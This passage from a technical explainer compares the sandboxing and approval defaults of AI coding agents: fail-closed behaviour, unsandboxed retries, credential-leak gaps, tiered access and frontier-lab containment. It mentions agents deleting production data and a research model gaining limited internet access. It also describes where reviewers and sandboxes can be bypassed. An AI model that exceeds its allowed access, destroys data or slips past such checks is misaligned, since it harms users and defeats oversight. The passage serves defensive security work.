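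Railway later recovered the data. It already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. Railway then extended the delay to the API and to the backups. Replit similarly keeps a removed production database for seven days. Such a delay works without anyone predicting which deletions are mistakes, but someone has to notice the loss before the delay ends.

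Code and data also need to return to the same point in time. By default, Replit's rollback feature restores the code but not the database, and the production database needs a separate restore. If the agent changed both, the old code may not work with the new tables. The database company Neon suggests taking a database snapshot with every change the agent makes, so that developers can restore code and data together.

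Restoring a live database from a snapshot removes legitimate changes made since the snapshot. With hourly snapshots, a shop could lose up to an hour of orders. Some services, including Replit, can restore a database to a chosen moment, which reduces the loss if the owner knows when the deletion happened.

If the harness deletes the sandbox after each task, it also removes any malicious programs installed there and any credentials or private code left over from the task. But the mounted workspace is on the host, so it survives, along with any hooks or instructions the agent planted in it. Having the agent work on a copy is safer, because the developer can transfer only the changes that pass review. The harness should also revoke the task's tokens when it deletes the sandbox, since a thief may already have copies.

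## How do current agents combine policy checks with isolation?

OpenAI's Codex puts commands in a sandbox from the start and reviews only the ones that need to leave it. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code has a second model review most commands and keeps the sandbox off until the user turns it on. The code editor Cursor uses a sandbox where it can and a reviewing model elsewhere. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, supports several kinds of sandbox but starts without one.

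### Four sets of defaults

The table describes agents that run on a developer's own computer. WSL2 is a Windows feature that runs Linux, and tool servers are outside programs that users connect to an agent.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it | No |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt or a container |
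| Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Landlock and seccomp | Docker, Podman, gVisor or LXC |
| Windows | Its own sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 | Only the Linux one in WSL2 | The Linux one in WSL2 | Its own sandbox or a container |
| Network in the sandbox | Off | No domains until someone approves them | Nearly 100 listed domains | Open in the default macOS profile |
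| What runs outside | Tool servers, app connectors, browser control | File and web tools, tool servers, hooks | Tool servers, web fetches, commands the user has pre-approved | Little, if the whole program runs in the sandbox |
| If the sandbox can't start | Refuses the command in most cases | Runs it without a sandbox | Asks for approval | Unclear |

In 2026, Anthropic and Cursor changed their default policy checks more than their sandboxes. Claude Code now starts all interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Cursor made a similar feature, Auto-review, its recommended default on 29 May, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. By default, Claude Code therefore has a model reviewing commands but no sandbox, so a harmful command that the model misses runs with the user's full authority.

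Claude Code's sandbox leaves some gaps. Sandboxed commands can write only to the workspace and a few other folders, but they can read almost the whole computer, including credentials files, unless the user blocks specific paths. According to Anthropic, such a block doesn't apply to the agent's built-in Read tool, which follows permission rules instead. To protect a credentials file from both sandboxed commands and the Read tool, the user has to write a rule for each. The list of permitted domains likewise limits shell commands but not the built-in tool for fetching web pages.

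By default, Cursor's sandbox lets commands read the folder that holds SSH keys, according to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, and the default list of allowed network destinations includes GitHub and several cloud storage services. A command that the policy check misses could read a key and send it to a stranger's account on one of those services. Version 3.23, released on 1 October, added an optional setting that hides most files outside the workspace, including SSH keys. Cursor also gives a project's own sandbox file priority over the user's, and one value in that file turns the sandbox off, so developers have reason to read that file before running an agent on a downloaded project.

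Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a default macOS profile that restricts writes but allows network access and broad reads. A user who turns on the sandbox with this profile would still lose the credentials in the setup-script case. The guide also describes a second method, which sandboxes individual tools. It explains how to turn this method off but doesn't state whether it is on by default.

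Fewer people now use Gemini CLI. In *An important update*, Google announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026, and offered Antigravity CLI as the replacement. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that companies with suitable licences and people with paid API keys can keep using Gemini CLI. Google warned that Antigravity CLI would not have every Gemini CLI feature at first, so people who switch should test their sandbox again.

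### When the sandbox can't start

If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting is on. With that setting on, Claude Code refuses to start on native Windows, where it has no sandbox. Anthropic suggests moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container. If a required sandbox breaks partway through a session, Claude Code refuses each further sandboxed command but keeps the session open.

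Codex mostly fails closed. On macOS, it refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Codex also refuses combinations of file rules that its Linux or Windows sandbox doesn't support. But OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* found that, in code from February 2026, the older Landlock method on Linux silently ran with weaker protection on kernels without Landlock. OpenAI has since made bubblewrap the default and kept the Landlock method as a fallback.

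Version 0.115.0 of Codex included its own copy of bubblewrap, which broke the default sandbox on some Ubuntu computers. OpenAI traced the fault to Ubuntu's AppArmor rules, which let the system's copy of bubblewrap create user namespaces but blocked other copies. Codex failed closed, so commands didn't run unprotected, but the agent couldn't work properly for affected users, and their quickest remedy was full access mode. Codex now looks for the system's copy first.

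Cursor falls back to its policy check when its sandbox is unavailable. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the sandbox needs kernel 6.2 or later on Linux, and on older kernels Cursor asks for approval before running a command. An approved command runs without a sandbox. Cursor has also warned users that Auto-review "is not a security boundary", because the reviewing model can allow actions it should block and block actions it should allow.

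Google's guide doesn't cover what Gemini CLI does when its sandbox can't start. A team can find out by selecting the Docker sandbox, stopping Docker and asking the agent to run a harmless command.

Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can confine all of Claude Code rather than only its shell commands, handles missing settings more safely. If its settings file doesn't exist, the runtime starts with no network access and almost no writable folders, according to Anthropic. If the file contains an error, the runtime does not start. In either case, a mistake stops legitimate work, which the user will notice. This design follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

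### How Codex starts a command on Linux

If Codex runs the setup script from the reference case with default settings, the script can write to the workspace and temporary folders but has no network access. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the README for the helper program that builds the sandbox, describes these limits.

1. The helper looks for bubblewrap in the usual program folders but ignores any copy in the current working folder. A downloaded project therefore can't supply a fake one. If the helper finds none, it uses the copy that comes with Codex, and Codex shows a warning.
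2. Bubblewrap creates new user and process namespaces. Because the network is off, it creates a new network namespace too.
3. Bubblewrap mounts the computer's whole file system read-only, then mounts the workspace again with write access.
4. It makes certain folders in the workspace read-only again, including `.git`, which holds the project's history and hooks, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. If one of these doesn't exist yet, bubblewrap blocks its path so that the script can't create it.
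5. The helper starts a second time, now inside the namespaces. It sets the "no new privileges" flag and installs a seccomp filter that restricts network calls.
6. The helper replaces itself with the setup script, which inherits all these limits.

The order of the steps matters because, on some systems, bubblewrap is a set-user-ID program that needs extra authority to create namespaces. Setting the flag in step 5 first would take that authority away. According to OpenOxide's account, this is why the helper is started twice.

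The script can now read the cloud credentials, because step 3 hides nothing, but it can't send them anywhere or delete the documents. It also can't download its libraries, so Codex has to ask for network access. If the user approves unrestricted access, the theft succeeds. The user can avoid this by writing a permission profile that hides credential files or limits the script to named hosts.

Making all of `.git` read-only also protects the project's earlier versions from a command that deletes the workspace. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the hooks and settings in that folder, so their agents can commit changes without approval, but a command that the policy check misses can erase the project's history.

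When a user permits some hosts, Codex keeps the separate network namespace and adds a small bridge to a proxy outside it. This feature also introduced a possible weakness. Until a fix in April 2026, another process under the same user ID might have been able to read or change the bridge's memory. The helper now blocks the system calls that would allow this.

The cloud version of Codex runs in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The setup phase has network access and installs libraries, and then the agent works offline unless the user changes this. Secrets are available only during setup, so commands the agent runs later can't read them, but a malicious library could still steal them during installation.

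### Approvals that remove the sandbox

A sandbox sometimes blocks a legitimate command, so most of these agents have a way to rerun it outside the sandbox. Claude Code tells the model which host or file the command couldn't reach, and the model can then request an unsandboxed retry. The user decides whether to allow the retry in Manual mode, and the reviewing model decides in auto mode. If permission checks are bypassed, the retry runs without approval.

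If a user has written a rule to allow a command such as `curl`, which transfers data over the network, Claude Code also applies that rule when it retries the command outside the sandbox, without prompting the user. The user may have written the rule only to avoid repeated questions about a command that was safe inside the sandbox. Users can turn off these retries with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting, or add a rule that makes Claude Code always ask.

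Codex's Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox's limits, so actions inside the sandbox run without review. Cursor does much the same. The reviewer therefore makes fewer decisions, but a mistake can do more harm because an approved command may run with the user's full access.

The earlier hypothetical figures show how much retries can matter. A missed action causes 100 units of damage without isolation and 5 inside a sandbox, and the reviewer misses 11% of harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful attempts and, whenever the sandbox blocks one, asks to retry it outside the sandbox.

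| Arrangement | Expected harm from ten attempts |
|---|---:|
| Reviewer, no sandbox | 110 |
| Sandbox with no review inside, and reviewed retries outside | 155 |
| Sandbox with no review inside, and no retries | 50 |
| Reviewer for every command, in a sandbox with no retries | 5.5 |

In the second row, each attempt does 5 units of damage in the sandbox, and 11% go on to do the full 100. This is close to a worst case, because many harmful commands would never lead to a retry, and a request to leave the sandbox gives the reviewer a useful warning. But if a sandbox replaces review and the same reviewer can still remove the sandbox, the result can be worse than review alone.

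A narrower exception reduces this risk. Gemini CLI can request extra permissions for one run, such as access to a particular folder, while keeping its other limits in place. In auto mode, Claude Code can list the hosts a single command needs to reach, and the reviewing model judges the list along with the command. These permissions end when the command does, so a mistaken approval exposes only the requested folder or hosts rather than the whole account.

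### Fewer prompts and broken tools

*Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports the 40% fall in interruptions at Cursor mentioned earlier.

Both figures come from companies describing their own products, and they measure convenience, not harm prevented. Fewer prompts could improve security indirectly, since people refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. The 84% figure also predates auto mode, which removes most prompts in another way. A developer who turns on the sandbox today would probably see a smaller drop in prompts but would gain as much protection as before.

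The main drawback of isolation is that some tools stop working. Anthropic's list for Claude Code includes Docker, some browsers used for testing, and the macOS versions of several cloud tools. Most database programs can't connect even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy that carries the sandbox's network traffic. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't reach a web server that the developer started outside the sandbox.

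These failures can be hard to recognise. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a catalogue of problems with Claude Code's sandbox, notes that they look like unrelated bugs, such as "address already in use". Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent also had trouble with them and kept repeating the same blocked command. It recovered much better once the error message named the restriction and, in some cases, suggested asking for more access.

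Anthropic's fix for many tools that don't work in the sandbox is to run them outside it, with the user's full access. These can include database programs and Docker, which can do more damage than most commands. Some other fixes weaken protection just as much. One setting lets browsers and similar programs create their own user namespaces, and Anthropic warns users who choose it not to rely on any of the sandbox's restrictions to stop a malicious command.

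Setting up a sandbox also takes work. On a Mac, Claude Code and Codex use Apple's built-in Seatbelt, so the user installs nothing. On Linux, Claude Code needs bubblewrap and a program that relays network traffic, and some Ubuntu users must also add an AppArmor rule.

Isolating agents has been harder on Windows. OpenAI rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex needs the developer's own tools and files and because some editions of Windows don't include it, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI's first design used Windows file permissions to limit where Codex could write. A later, stronger design runs commands under separate accounts with few privileges and adds firewall rules. The first design remains as a fallback with weaker network protection. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox marks the files the agent may change as less trusted, and the marks remain after the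 session ends.

People run agents directly on their computers with no sandbox partly because sandboxes can break their tools and partly because the agents need local files. Betts and colleagues reported that only a third of requests on supported platforms ran with Cursor's sandbox, although they wrote before Auto-review became the recommended default. Most of the accidental deletions by Codex in July 2026 also happened in full access mode. Making ordinary tools work inside the sandbox is therefore part of securing agents, because developers lose its protection when they turn it off.

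Codex's Linux sandbox may not start inside a container. In that case, OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and giving Codex full access within it. OpenAI recommends this only for trusted code and warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the Codex login.

### Which control should decide what

Companies that sell isolation tend to argue that a strong enough boundary makes approval unnecessary. Docker runs agents in its microVM sandboxes without permission prompts by default, saying "The sandbox is the safety, not the prompt". A good argument for this is that a policy check can't follow the processes that a command starts, whereas the sandbox limits all of them and doesn't depend on a person staying alert.

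The developer's project folder is synchronised with Docker's VM, so code that the agent writes there can later run outside the VM. Docker's claim that there is "no path back to the host" is therefore too strong. A VM also doesn't protect a company database that the agent has permission to change.

Defenders of policy engines point out that the kernel cannot recognise some harm. Suppose an agent issues refunds through a payment service. As with the emails in Microsoft's example, the kernel cannot distinguish a $20 refund from a $20,000 one, but a policy engine can read the amount in the tool call and require a person's approval above $100.

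But that rule covers only refunds that go through the tool. If the payment credentials are also in the sandbox, the agent can write a short script that contacts the service directly, and the policy engine receives only a request to run a script. The company needs isolation to close this gap. It can keep the credentials in a gateway outside the sandbox, apply the $100 rule there, and let the sandbox connect only to the gateway, so that each refund has to pass the check.

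Combining isolation with a policy check comes closer to Anderson's reference monitor than either control does alone. Isolation prevents the agent from avoiding the check or rewriting its rules, which a policy check usually can't do by itself. The rules specify which refunds are acceptable. The company still has to write sensible rules, and the gateway becomes a valuable target for attackers.

NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing agents offers a way to divide access to a developer's computer. It has four tiers.

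| Tier | Rule | In the setup-script case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation forbids access to critical files, and no user can approve an exception | The script can't read the cloud credentials |
| 2 | The agent may read and write in the workspace without asking, except for settings files | The script can build the project |
| 3 | The organisation lists specific exceptions that the work needs | The script can download from one package server |
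| 4 | The agent may do nothing else unless the user approves that one action | Deleting the documents needs approval |

The operating system and a proxy can enforce the first three tiers on every process, so the policy check only has to handle the fourth. A person then answers fewer questions, and a wrong answer can't expose the files in the first tier. This division also fits the evidence that people are better at judging obvious destruction than credential theft.

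Current products can express much of this. In Claude Code, any level of settings can ban reading a credentials file, and no other level can remove the ban. Codex lets administrators define the profiles that employees may choose from. The tiers help less with harm that depends on business meaning, such as an excessive refund. Preventing that harm still requires a rule about the content of the action.

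Anthropic considers Claude Code's shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work because the file tools, hooks and tool servers run outside it. Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a VM or the sandbox runtime. It treats this isolation as essential when the user has bypassed permission checks, and as an extra layer of protection in auto mode. It would be safer to treat isolation as essential in auto mode too, because auto mode's miss rate varies so much between tests.

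### Servers and laboratories

A company that runs many agents on servers can't expect someone to answer permission prompts, so it has to settle each agent's access in advance. NVIDIA designed OpenShell for this, combining Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy. In Red Hat's test, neither OpenShell nor Kata Containers alone stopped both attacks, which is a reason to run OpenShell inside Kata.

Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for Kubernetes, gives operators a standard way to create a separate environment for each agent, keep it running between tasks and remove it afterwards. The operator chooses the isolation technology, such as gVisor or Kata. An Agent Sandbox environment on ordinary containers would still share the server's kernel, so a buyer can't judge the strength of the boundary from the name alone.

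Laboratories that train the most capable models face the same problem with higher stakes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the company's practice since then. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

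Continual testing is a good idea for smaller teams too, because one new mount or permitted host can break a sandbox that worked the day before. An emergency stop can limit a long attack, but the sandbox has to prevent fast damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data needed nine seconds, and the 35 seconds for an emergency stop start only after a person or system notices a problem.

### Choosing a set-up

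The last comparison covers the setup script under four configurations. The container and the VM contain only the workspace, with no credentials from outside it. The container has unrestricted network access, while the VM can connect to only one package server. The seccomp row uses Docker's default profile with no other isolation.

| Set-up | Can the script steal the cloud credentials? | Can it delete the documents? | Can it install libraries? | Can a kernel flaw expose the host? | Suitable tasks |
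|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Work on a disposable machine with no secrets; commands the developer has read and would run personally |
| Container | No, but it can send out the workspace | No | Yes | Yes | Everyday building and testing of trusted projects |
| Seccomp alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though through fewer system calls | A fixed program with known needs, as an extra layer; not an agent with a shell |
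| VM with restricted egress | No | No | Yes, from the permitted server | Only if the attack also breaks out of the VM | Unattended agents, strangers' code and work with valuable secrets elsewhere on the machine |
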